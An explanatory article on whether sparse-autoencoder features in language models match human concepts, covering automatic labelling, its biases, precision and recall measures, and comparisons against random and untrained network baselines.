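# Designing unbiased tests of whether model features match human concepts

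## Why named features are weak evidence of shared concepts

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. To work out what those numbers stand for, interpretability researchers often break them down into recurring patterns, called features, and give each feature a short name in ordinary language, such as "legal text" or "DNA sequence". This approach works well enough on large language models (networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text) that millions of features now have names.

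Feature names are poor evidence for the shared-concept hypothesis, the claim that networks and humans divide up the world in much the same way. Some people read success at naming features as a sign that the hypothesis is true, and it may well be. But any person or language model asked to name a pattern will use a human concept, whether or not the network has that concept.

### From neurons to latents

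A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer of the network, every token has its own list of numbers, called activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. Neurons are hard to interpret because they are usually polysemantic, meaning that each responds to more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

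The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature gets its own direction, a weighted combination of many neurons. Features that rarely occur together can then share neurons without much confusion. For example, features for Arabic and Korean can share neurons because few passages contain both languages. On this view, the directions are what researchers should interpret, since a single neuron can be part of several features.

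A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to find these directions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, call it the most widely adopted framework for the purpose. The SAE rewrites an activation vector x as a sum:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a fixed offset, each dᵢ is a direction of length one, and fᵢ(x) is the strength with which that direction is present. To get the strengths, the SAE multiplies the activation vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds an offset and sets every negative result to zero. Training then minimises a loss with two terms:

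loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared error between the original vector and its reconstruction x̂. The second is the total activity, and it pushes most strengths to exactly zero, so that only a few directions are used to reconstruct the vector for any one token. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the researcher gives up for sparsity. Each unit of the resulting dictionary is called a latent, and researchers then name these latents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer with only 512 neurons, and studied a dictionary with 4,096 latents in detail.

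Nothing in that loss refers to words, meanings or people, and human categories enter at the next step. Named latents look like evidence of shared concepts because humans recognise the patterns, even though the procedure that found them has no human categories built into it.

### How a latent gets its name

People can't read through a hundred thousand latents by hand. OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced the method that most later work follows. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2, and then graded its own explanations. Researchers soon applied the method to latents.

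Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a typical method for labeling features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run the model over a sample of 10 million tokens and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they pick 40 short passages in which it is active, mark the active tokens, list the activation strengths, and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. One latent was active on phrases about returning, retreating, circling back and regression. It was labeled as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often indicating a return or reversal.

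A label always comes back, so the next step is to check it. An automatic interpretability score measures how well a language model that has only the label can predict where the latent is active. There are three common versions:

- In simulation, the scoring model guesses the latent's strength on every token of a passage, and the score is the correlation between the guesses and the true strengths.
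- In detection, it sees whole passages and picks out those in which the latent is active.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks fall on the tokens that really activate the latent.

These scores do catch bad labels. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a latent labeled "third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another latent's label described nouns for "people, places, ideas, or concepts", which covers most nouns. It scored 0.68 and 0.56, while guessing on a balanced set scores about 0.5. When people rated how well 81 labels fitted their passages, their ratings correlated with the fuzzing scores at 0.69 and with the detection scores at 0.59. Most of OpenAI's original neuron explanations scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000 of 307,200 reached 0.8.

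Naming can fail, so a high score is informative. It shows that the label predicts the latent's activity on the test passages, but it doesn't measure whether the network groups things into the same concepts as people do.

### What people infer from the names

Few researchers explicitly argue that a network has human concepts because they can name most of its latents after such concepts. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) find that Anthropic admits in its papers that some features have no clean interpretation, while its research programme as a whole relies on features matching human concepts. They also cite an earlier review's warning that there is no principled reason why a language model's features should be interpretable to humans.

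The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, would supply such a reason. It has three parts. Abstractability is the claim that the physical world permits short summaries. For example, to predict how a box of gas will affect its surroundings, one needs its energy, volume and number of particles, but not the position of each particle. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people already use. Convergence is the claim that many different kinds of learning system will arrive at roughly the same summaries.

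Named latents bear on the second and third parts and hardly touch the first. Even there they are weak evidence, because a language model learns from human writing and could pick up our categories by imitation. The shared-concept hypothesis would then hold for that model, but we would learn little about what a different learner would find. The forum post *An ontology of representations limits of universality* extends this objection to data from satellites, medical scanners and protein crystallography, which also come through human instruments and human choices about what to record. A more modest alternative, the *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, compares shared concepts to the similar body shapes of sharks and dolphins. On this view, similar pressures produce similar results, but the similarity may not survive a change of architecture or training.

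Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and much of it gets easier if a system's internal categories match ours. Developers could look for the system's concept of honesty or harm, monitor it, and perhaps define the system's goals in terms of it. *An ontology of representations limits of universality* traces a good deal of optimism in the field to this hope, and to the expectation that models will become more familiar inside as they get larger. If the named latents would have turned up even in a model whose concepts didn't match ours, they don't support that optimism.

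### Where labelling bias comes from

Labelling bias is the tendency of a labelling procedure to return human concepts whether or not the network has them. It has several sources, and fixing one does not necessarily fix the others.

The most basic problem is vocabulary. Older methods tested a network against a fixed list of concepts and missed anything not on it. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes how free-text labels replaced those lists, but these labels are still limited to human language. OpenAI conceded that a neuron might represent a single concept that humans don't understand or have no word for. A labeller facing such a neuron will give the nearest available phrase or join several phrases with "and" and "or", which can describe nearly any set of passages if the label is long enough.

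People also tend to see patterns where there is little to find. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining language models, lists confirmation bias and over-interpretation among the field's persistent risks. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, compare inspecting visualisations to a Rorschach test, in which researchers see their own expectations. Labelling instructions can make this worse. The prompt that Paulo and colleagues use tells the labelling model to describe the text features common to the examples, which assumes that there are some. The examples are also seldom pure noise, because human text is full of human categories before a network processes it. This may partly explain why Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, got similar scores from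 trained networks and networks that had learned nothing.

A label also depends on which examples the labeller sees. Showing only the passages where a latent is most active makes it look more specific than it is. One latent in Bricken and colleagues' model responds to Arabic script. Where it is strongly active, 98% of the tokens are Arabic, but where it is barely active, only 25% are. Even 25% is far above the 0.13% of Arabic in the training data, so the label describes a real pattern, but a labeller who saw only the strongest activations would not learn that three-quarters of the tokens at the weakest level are not Arabic. Paulo and colleagues found that, across several hundred latents, labels written from the strongest examples were specific but became less accurate as the activations got weaker. Scoring the labels on the same strong examples hides this loss of accuracy. Sampling from the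 whole range when writing labels can make them too broad to mean much.

Choosing which latents to show has a similar effect. Bricken and colleagues say they picked their showcase latents (Arabic, Hebrew, DNA and base64-encoded text) because these were easy to analyse, and readers remember the showcase. The same team also excluded 460 of the 4,096 latents before assessing how interpretable the typical latent was. Of these, 168 were never active, and leaving them out does no harm. The other 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million and behaved oddly. There may have been good technical reasons to drop them, but if a network did hold concepts that people lack, rare and odd latents would be one place to look. Hand inspection can't easily correct for this because, according to Kim and colleagues, studies typically check around a hundred latents from dictionaries of 16,384 to 262,144.

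The last source of weakness is the judge. Language models learned their concepts from human text, and in the standard pipeline one language model writes the label and another, or the same one, grades it. Kim and colleagues call this a self-referential loop with no ground truth outside it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which reports on a library of over 33,000 machine-named concepts, describes how this loop can go wrong. When words cluster for superficial reasons, one model can give the cluster a fluent name and a second model, looking at the same words, can rate the name as coherent, even though no person would have recognised the concept. Feldhus and Kopf raise a related doubt about simulation, where a high score may reflect the scoring model's skill at matching patterns more than the quality of the label.

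An early audit suggests that the worry is justified. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 rated as well explained and tested each explanation as a prediction of when the neuron would be active. Even these explanations were far from faithful. Labels and labelling models have both improved since, so the size of that gap is out of date, but the structure of the loop is the same. Kim and colleagues poll several models, which helps with careless errors, but they accept that agreement among models may reflect shared biases.

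### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule makes the weakness of the inference exact. Suppose a study reports that naming succeeded, by whatever threshold it used. Then:

odds after the study = odds before × P(success if concepts are shared) ÷ P(success if they are not)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, and it is all that the study contributes. In an invented example, naming succeeds 95% of the time when a network shares our concepts and 90% of the time when it doesn't, because labellers are good at finding names. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so someone who gave the hypothesis a 50% chance should now give it about 51%. If the second rate were 50%, the same success would take them to 66%, and if it were 10%, to 90%. These results differ only because of how often naming succeeds when the hypothesis is false, which an ordinary naming study doesn't measure.

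Naming thousands of latents could make a small difference in success rates informative, but only if researchers knew how often a latent gets a good name when the model shares human concepts and how often it gets one when the model does not. If those rates were 95% and 90%, we would expect about 950 good names among 1,000 independent latents in the first case and 900 in the second, and chance alone would rarely close a gap of 50. But the rates depend on the labelling model, the prompt, the choice of examples and the threshold for a good score, and any of these could plausibly shift the count by more than 50. A count of 930 therefore cannot be interpreted until someone has measured how many good names the same procedure produces when there are no shared concepts to find.

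An unbiased test must therefore make the two rates differ and show that they do. This is hard because nobody has a trained network known to be full of non-human concepts, so researchers have to build stand-ins and argue about how good they are.

Three years before OpenAI's automatic labels, Leavitt and Morcos, then at Facebook AI Research, called for all interpretability claims to be ones that could turn out false, each with a stated alternative and a baseline for comparison. Their cautionary example was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' learned parameters with random ones and found that many of the methods drew nearly the same maps as before. A simple edge detector, which has no access to the network, often drew similar ones. People find edges striking, so the maps looked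 right in every case. Leavitt and Morcos wrote that the methods gave "the answer we wanted to hear regardless of whether or not it was true", so a convincing map has a likelihood ratio close to one as evidence of how the network decides.

They also showed how to strengthen a weak claim in stages, using the example of neurons that respond selectively to one kind of input. The claim that these neurons are the "foundation" of a network's function is untestable. The claim that selective neurons should exist if selectivity matters is testable but weak, because some would appear by chance and nobody has said how many. A better version predicts that removing selective neurons will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest version predicts that the loss will grow with each neuron's selectivity, on inputs that contain its preferred feature, and includes for comparison a rival account in which directions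 spread across many neurons matter more.

"If networks share our concepts, we should find latents that people can name" is a weak claim. To strengthen it, a researcher has to say how many nameable latents the same procedure would find in a network without shared concepts, and how many more it must find in a real network.

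## What it means for a feature to match a human concept

To count matches between features and human concepts, researchers first have to decide what a match is. Someone who says that a network has a feature for Arabic or for honesty could mean any of five things:

- Recognition: people can tell what activates the feature. To measure this, researchers show people some examples and see whether they can pick out others.
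- Agreement: the feature is active on the same cases as a named concept. The usual measures are precision and recall.
- Decodability: the network's activations contain enough information to work out whether the concept is present. The measure is how well a small trained classifier does at this.
- Use: the network uses the feature in the way the concept implies. Researchers test this by changing the feature and watching the output.
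- Coverage: the network's features, taken together, divide up a subject as people do. This requires a count in both directions, from features to concepts and from concepts to features.

It is easy to take evidence for one of these as evidence for the next, but they often come apart.

### Recognition, with or without words

Researchers disagree about whether a feature must be describable in words to count as interpretable. *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs for discovery, defines a concept as a characteristic that an input may or may not have, and specifies each concept in natural language. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, reject the assumption that an interpretable latent must have a meaning that can be put into words. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively, and so tell examples that activate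 it from examples that don't.

In one study, the researchers tested themselves on 56 latents, picking the one passage in five that didn't activate the latent. They were right 65% of the time, against 20% by chance. This shows that people can do the task without being given a written label, but they may well form one themselves, such as "these are all about cooking", before choosing.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, separately measured how well people could locate and describe features from six image models. Some participants clicked on the part of a new picture where they expected a feature to be active, and others described the feature in writing. A feature can be easy to locate and hard to describe, or the reverse. But models that scored well on one task mostly scored well on the other, with a correlation of 0.84 between location scores and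 the plausibility of the descriptions. Requiring a written description would therefore change whether some features count as matching a human concept, but perhaps not which models are more interpretable. People's confidence was a poor guide to their performance, since they were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest location score.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) takes a middle position. It accepts that some description may exist for any concept, but argues that the description may be too long to be useful and proposes inventing new words instead. If this is right, calling a concept "expressible in words" is only meaningful with a limit on the number of words.

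### Agreement with a named concept

To measure agreement, researchers treat the latent as a detector. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), for example, any activation above zero counts as a detection. Two numbers then describe how well it detects the concept:

precision = cases where the latent is active and the concept is present ÷ all cases where the latent is active

recall = cases where the latent is active and the concept is present ÷ all cases where the concept is present

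Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show why both are necessary. They imagine six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that is active only on the dogs and the cat. As a detector of animals the neuron has perfect precision, but its recall is only 0.5. As a detector of dogs it has perfect recall, but its precision is 0.67. Only "pets" gets 1 on both. (Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as the detector, so they use the two words the other way round.)

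Rare concepts cause more trouble. Suppose that 1,000 tokens in a million belong to DNA sequences, and that a latent is active on 90% of these and on 1% of everything else:

| | DNA | Not DNA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Latent inactive | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |

The latent classifies about 99% of all tokens correctly, and its recall is 90%. But its precision is only about 8%, because just 900 of the 10,890 tokens it is active on are DNA. A latent that was never active would have a higher accuracy, 99.9%.

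Another common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't reveal the problem either. It is the probability that the latent is more active on a randomly chosen DNA token than on a randomly chosen other token, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. If the latent in the example is either on or off, its AUROC is 0.945. Testing it on equal numbers of DNA and other tokens, as many automatic scoring methods do, would raise its precision to 99%, because the test would leave out most of the other tokens on which the latent is active.

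Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by adding wrong labels to a correct concept, or removing correct ones, and checking whether the score fell. Accuracy and AUROC often did not fall when the concept was rare. Correlation and the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), both passed. The DNA latent has an F1 of about 0.15.

A latent can be easy to interpret and still have poor recall. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model passages that activated a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many also activated the latent. They studied an SAE with a million latents, trained on Google's open model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new passages doesn't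 explain the failures, because blinded raters judged 79% of the passages that didn't activate the latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did.

That is only 6% of the well-scored latents, but Tian and colleagues had already filtered out almost four-fifths of their sample, largely because the latents were too rare or stopped responding when the passages were shortened. One known cause of low recall is absorption, in which a "maths" latent stays inactive on algebra because a more specific "algebra" latent activates instead.

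### Decodability and use

Researchers test whether a concept is decodable by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts human labels from the activations. If a latent agrees well with a concept, the concept must be decodable on that data, because the latent is computed from the activations. But the result may not carry over to other data. For example, a latent may agree with "spotted breast" in bird photographs only because it responds to a species that usually has one.

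In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested for this by editing photographs of birds to change one attribute and keep the rest of the bird the same. In one common type of SAE, latents from larger dictionaries agreed better with the labels but responded much less reliably to the edits.

Concepts can also be decodable when no single latent agrees with them. All of Klotz and colleagues' latents fell well short of a probe given the same activations. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that probes could recover voice, tense, sentiment and subject area almost perfectly from labelled sentences, but generally needed about ten latents to do so. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, a flexible enough probe can reach high accuracy by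 exploiting noise, even when there is little to find.

Even when a probe succeeds on a fair test, that doesn't show that the network uses the concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many different directions can give equally accurate probes, and the network may use none of them. In *Decodability is not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in a model that had to judge statements "True" or "False" under instructions to answer wrongly. They listed the 100 latents most aligned with the probe and the 100 that most affected the model's answer, and only 12 were on both lists. Removing latents on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of latents relevant only to the probe changed 6%, and removing the same number at random changed 1%.

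A feature that matches a concept should also affect the output in the way the concept predicts. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 of the shared latents, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, and the model became no more accurate. This result fits latents that favour the answer "True" at least as well as latents that represent truth. Even if a latent responds to a concept in the input, it may not have the predicted effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) reports that latents selected for how they respond to input are relatively poor at steering (changing what the model writes by artificially raising a latent's value).

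The Arabic latent described earlier does better. When Bricken and colleagues removed it, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. This is good evidence because the SAE's training doesn't use the model's output, so it could not have produced the agreement between what activates the latent and how the latent affects that output.

### Coverage in both directions

The Arabic result covers only one latent out of thousands. To tell whether a network divides up a whole subject as people do, we need to know what share of its features match human concepts and what share of human concepts have a matching feature.

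Suppose people use ten concepts for some subject and a network has 100 features for it. If ten of the features match the ten concepts, every human concept has a feature, but 90% of the features match nothing that people use. If instead all 100 features match finer versions of just two of the concepts, every feature makes sense to people, but eight of their concepts are missing. A researcher could report complete success in the first case by counting only the concepts that have a matching feature, and in the second by counting only the features that make sense to people.

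Mueller and colleagues' scores come close to measuring both directions. Most latents that helped to predict any of the four concepts were specific to one of them, but each concept was spread over many latents. Steering the best latent for one concept often affected the others too. But the scores cover only four concepts, so they can't show whether a latent tracks something that people have no concept for.

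### Concepts people have and concepts they can learn

AlphaZero is a chess program that learned to play without human games. Earlier researchers had found many familiar chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for unfamiliar ones. They searched for directions in the network's activations that were associated with particular plans. They kept a direction only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if another AI system could learn from it. They then gave four top grandmasters puzzles based on these directions. The grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often after seeing the moves it made in example positions.

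Four players is a small sample, and how new the ideas were is debatable, since many combined known chess concepts in ways that break with traditional principles. But the study distinguishes concepts a person already has from those they can learn, which a recognition test doesn't do. A person already has a concept if they can sort new cases correctly before seeing any of the network's examples; if they can do so only afterwards, the concept is merely learnable. In a recognition test, someone who picks the odd one out of four passages may have learned the pattern during the test.

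Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines have different concepts, and expect even apparently shared ones to differ on close inspection. They think a network's concept of "sentiment" probably overlaps with ours without being the same. They may be right, but if any small difference rules out a match, two people rarely share a concept either. Researchers therefore need to decide before testing how much agreement is enough.

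### The base64 features

Base64 is a way of writing any computer data as a string of letters, digits and the symbols + and /. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, had one latent for Base64, while their dictionary with 4,096 latents had three.

One of the three latents seemed to respond simply to base64 text. To check this, the researchers wrote a program that scored how closely a string resembled a random sequence of base64 characters. The latent's activity had a correlation of only 0.38 with this score, compared with 0.74 for Arabic and 0.8 for DNA in the same kind of check. The researchers attributed most of the gap to the program, which also gave high scores to hexadecimal strings (made of the digits and the letters A to F), although a separate latent responded to those. But the base64 latent also tended not to activate on single digits.

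A second latent responded to those digits. The model puts neighbouring digits into the same token, so a token containing a single digit can't have another digit after it. The latent therefore gave much less weight to digits when predicting the next token. This gave the model a reason to treat base64 digits separately that people who use base64 don't have.

The third latent had no obvious rule, but it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The researchers therefore decoded its strongest examples and found stretches of ASCII, the standard code for plain English characters. Decoding only works in groups of four characters, so they had to search each example for the stretch that gave the most readable text. Such a search can find readable text by luck, but the strongest examples for the other two latents contained none.

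Whether "base64 that encodes plain text" is a human concept depends on the definition:

- On recognition, the answer is no by eye and probably yes with a decoder. This is awkward for both sides of the dispute about words, because the latent is easy to describe and very hard to recognise intuitively.
- On agreement, the strongest examples fit. To get precision and recall, someone would have to decode a large sample of base64 strings, including those where the latent is weak or inactive.
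- On decodability, a probe trained on those decoded strings would give an answer, even if the information turned out to be spread over several latents.
- On use, all three latents raise the probability of plausible base64 tokens. To show that the network uses the narrower concept, removing this latent would have to harm predictions on encoded text more than on other base64.
- On coverage, a category that most people would treat as one has become three, and only one of the three divisions would interest a programmer.

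Programmers know that base64 can encode text, so they already have the parts of this concept. But probably no one used the concept to sort strings by sight before seeing the latent, so it is closer to a learnable concept than to an existing one.

### What the shared-concept hypothesis needs

The shared-concept hypothesis says that networks and people have largely the same categories, so it is a claim about coverage. Evidence for it has to include agreement, to establish each individual match, and use, because an SAE can pick up patterns in the data that the network doesn't use. Decodability alone is too weak, because people supply the labels that train a probe, and activations that let probes recover our categories may also let them recover many others that nobody uses.

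Most naming studies measure recognition, which is insufficient for a different reason. People can recognise patterns that they had no concept for until someone showed them examples, but the hypothesis is about concepts people already have. If learnable concepts also counted, AlphaZero's unfamiliar plans would be evidence that it thinks about chess as grandmasters do, even though Schut and colleagues chose those plans because they were absent from human games.

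## Random and untrained baselines

To estimate how often a naming procedure finds human concepts where there are none, researchers run it on a null baseline, which is built to lack the property being tested. If the real network scores no higher than the baseline, its score can't be attributed to that property.

Researchers can randomise the network, the SAE or the input, so baselines differ in what they lack. A language model first looks up an embedding, a learned list of numbers, for each token, and its later layers transform that embedding. An SAE's encoder determines how strongly each latent is active, and its decoder contains the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. Researchers can randomise any of these parts and leave the rest unchanged.

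| Baseline | What it holds fixed | If the real thing scores higher | If the scores tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions in a trained network | The trained network and its inputs | The chosen neurons or latents are easier to interpret than arbitrary directions | The choice of directions didn't affect the score, though the network may still have learned human concepts |
| Shuffled weights | Inputs, architecture and the set of numbers in each weight matrix | The arrangement of the weights matters | Text and architecture are enough to get the score |
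| Weights at initialisation | Inputs and architecture | Training matters, but perhaps only because it changed the size of the weights | Text and architecture are enough to get the score |
| Re-randomised weights with trained embeddings | Inputs, embeddings and the typical size of the weights | The later layers learned something that affects the score | The embeddings are enough to get the score |
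| SAE with a frozen decoder | The trained network and a learned encoder | Learning the directions improves the score | The score doesn't depend on learning the directions |
| SAE with a frozen encoder | The trained network and a learned decoder | Learning when each latent should be active improves the score | The score doesn't depend on that learning |
| Noise in place of the input | The trained weights | The score depends on the text | The scoring method gives good marks for nothing |
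| Random latents matched on frequency and strength | The trained network and the SAE | The chosen latents matter more than equally active ones | Their effect is no larger than their activity alone would produce |

### Random directions in a trained network

The oldest of these comparisons comes from image recognition, where researchers used to interpret a neuron by looking at the images that activated it most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did the same for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of neurons. They used AlexNet, which was trained on photographs, and a network trained on handwritten digits. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the images for a neuron. For example, the images for one random direction were digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that meaning lies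 in the whole space of activations, not in individual neurons.

They judged the images by eye and didn't test an untrained network, so the tie could mean either that nearly every direction in a trained network is meaningful or that people can find a theme in any row of similar pictures. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) later compared neurons and random mixtures of neurons against a fixed list of concepts, and the neurons matched it better. This suggests that inspection by eye was too crude to reveal the difference.

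A tie with random directions can also be useful. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) describes a method for detecting, from a model's activations, whether it has had a certain kind of further training. The method used an SAE, so the researchers replaced the SAE with 32,768 random directions and kept about the same number active at a time. Detection still worked, though they tried only one random set. They correctly concluded that the signal was in the activations, so their result was not evidence about the SAE's features, and others could run the method without training an SAE.

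### Networks that have learned nothing

A random direction in a trained network may still reflect what the network has learned. To remove the learning, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer language model, then trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the SAE's latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find interpretations that made much sense.

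People rated the latents of the trained network as more interpretable, but the median automatic score was higher for the shuffled network. Single-token latents explain the difference, since a label like "the word 'file'" is easy to write and predicts the latent's activity almost perfectly. Among the remaining latents, those from the trained network scored higher. Heap and colleagues later cited this study as one in which automatic scores separated trained from random networks, but the scores did so only when single-token latents were excluded.

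The human ratings were also biased toward the trained network. Three of the 14 points available for each latent depended on whether its effect on the model's output made sense, and latents from a network with shuffled weights can't receive those points because the network's output is meaningless. Raters who know which network a latent came from could widen the gap further. The shuffled network's meaningless output also made a gap almost inevitable in a test where the language model Claude predicted which tokens each latent would make more likely. Median accuracy was 74% for the trained network and 50%, which is chance, for the shuffled one.

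Heap and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, on models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs at many layers of each model under five conditions:

- Trained: the ordinary network.
- Re-randomised, including embeddings: every weight is a random number, drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in that matrix.
- Re-randomised, excluding embeddings: the same, except that the matrices that convert tokens to activations and activations back to tokens keep their trained values.
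- Step 0: the weights the network had before training began.
- Noise control: the trained network, but each token gets a new random vector every time it occurs, so the same word never looks the same twice.

They then picked 100 latents at random from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B labelled the latents and took the fuzzing test.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the three random networks overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. The noise control's low scores show that the scoring model doesn't rate everything highly. A label scores well if the latent responds consistently to the text, and latents from a random network can do that as well as latents from a trained one. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave a similar pattern, as did changing the size and sparsity of the dictionary.

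The gap was wider in the smallest models, where the random networks scored relatively low, even though larger trained networks have presumably learned more. Dictionary size may explain this. The larger networks also had larger dictionaries, and Heap and colleagues suggest that latents in these are more specific and therefore easier to label.

Two latents from the random networks illustrate labelling bias. Each responded to a string of letters, whatever it meant, but the labelling model described a concept. One was active on the token "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The labelling model described it as nouns for individuals or entities "possessing or having authority over something". The other was active on "trainers", whether these were tennis coaches or Asics shoes. Its label mentioned units of measurement, abbreviations and people who train others.

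### A measure that separates trained from random networks

To find a difference that the scores had missed, Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. They took the passages in which a latent was most active, added up its activation on each distinct token, and divided by the total to get that token's share, pₜ. The token entropy is then:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers combine words into more abstract categories. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, a study of 3.5 million latents from five models, similarly found that single-token latents were concentrated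 at the very start of the network.

High entropy doesn't show that a latent is abstract, however, because the noise control also had consistently high entropy. Its latents were active on many tokens, with no pattern that anyone could describe. The trained networks differed in that some latents had both high entropy and a good interpretability score. These latents responded to many different words, and a label still predicted which ones. In the random networks, labels generally got worse as the range of words increased.

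This result suggests that counting the latents that score well on both measures is a better test than comparing average scores. But 100 latents per SAE is a small sample for finding a minority of abstract latents, and Heap and colleagues call their entropy analysis preliminary.

### Concepts already in the text

The simplest explanation for the overlap in scores is that the text already contains human concepts. People coined the word "tasks", for example, because they had a concept of a task. A random network gives that word a consistent pattern of activity, so an SAE can find a latent for it even though the network has learned nothing.

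Heap and colleagues show how this could work in a simplified case. Suppose that an input vector x is a sum of a few items from a long list, such as the few concepts present in a sentence:

x = Dz + noise

Here each column of D is the direction for one item, and z records which items are present, so most of its entries are zero. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces:

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

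The result is still a sum of the same few items, with WD in place of D as the list of directions. An SAE could therefore find the items after the random layer as well as before it. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so the researchers passed data through small random networks with a nonlinear step. The outputs looked at least as sparse as the inputs. But when the inputs were pure noise, the outputs were almost as sparse, so random networks may also create some of this structure. The experiments don't show which effect matters more in a large language model.

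If the text does supply the concepts, the SAE on a random network is picking up real patterns in the text. Its "tasks" latent can be recognisable to people and agree closely with a human category, but the network doesn't use that category to predict text, because its predictions are worthless. Likewise, a latent in a trained network that responds to a single word is weak evidence of what the network has learned, because it could have come from the text alone.

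If this explanation is right, random networks should do badly when the relevant concepts can't be identified from individual tokens. Board games provide a test. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied models trained on records of chess and Othello games. The records list the moves but never show the board, so a network has to infer where the pieces are.

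The researchers listed every combination of piece and square, such as "a knight on f3". For each one, they found the latent with the best F1 score. They called the average of these scores "coverage". They also tried to reconstruct the whole board using only latents with a precision of at least 95%, and scored the result with F1.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
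|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on a trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Probe on a trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The trained networks easily outperformed the untrained ones, so an untrained baseline doesn't always match a trained network. Heap and colleagues reply that language is a different kind of data. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and has its own meaning, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork (a knight attacking two pieces at once) needn't appear so neatly in the moves.

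They may be right, but the two studies also used different measures. Karvonen and colleagues compared latents with a list of concepts, while Heap and colleagues scored whatever labels a language model came up with. To tell whether the data or the measure caused the difference in results, someone would have to test the chess models with automatic labels, or random language models with a list of concepts.

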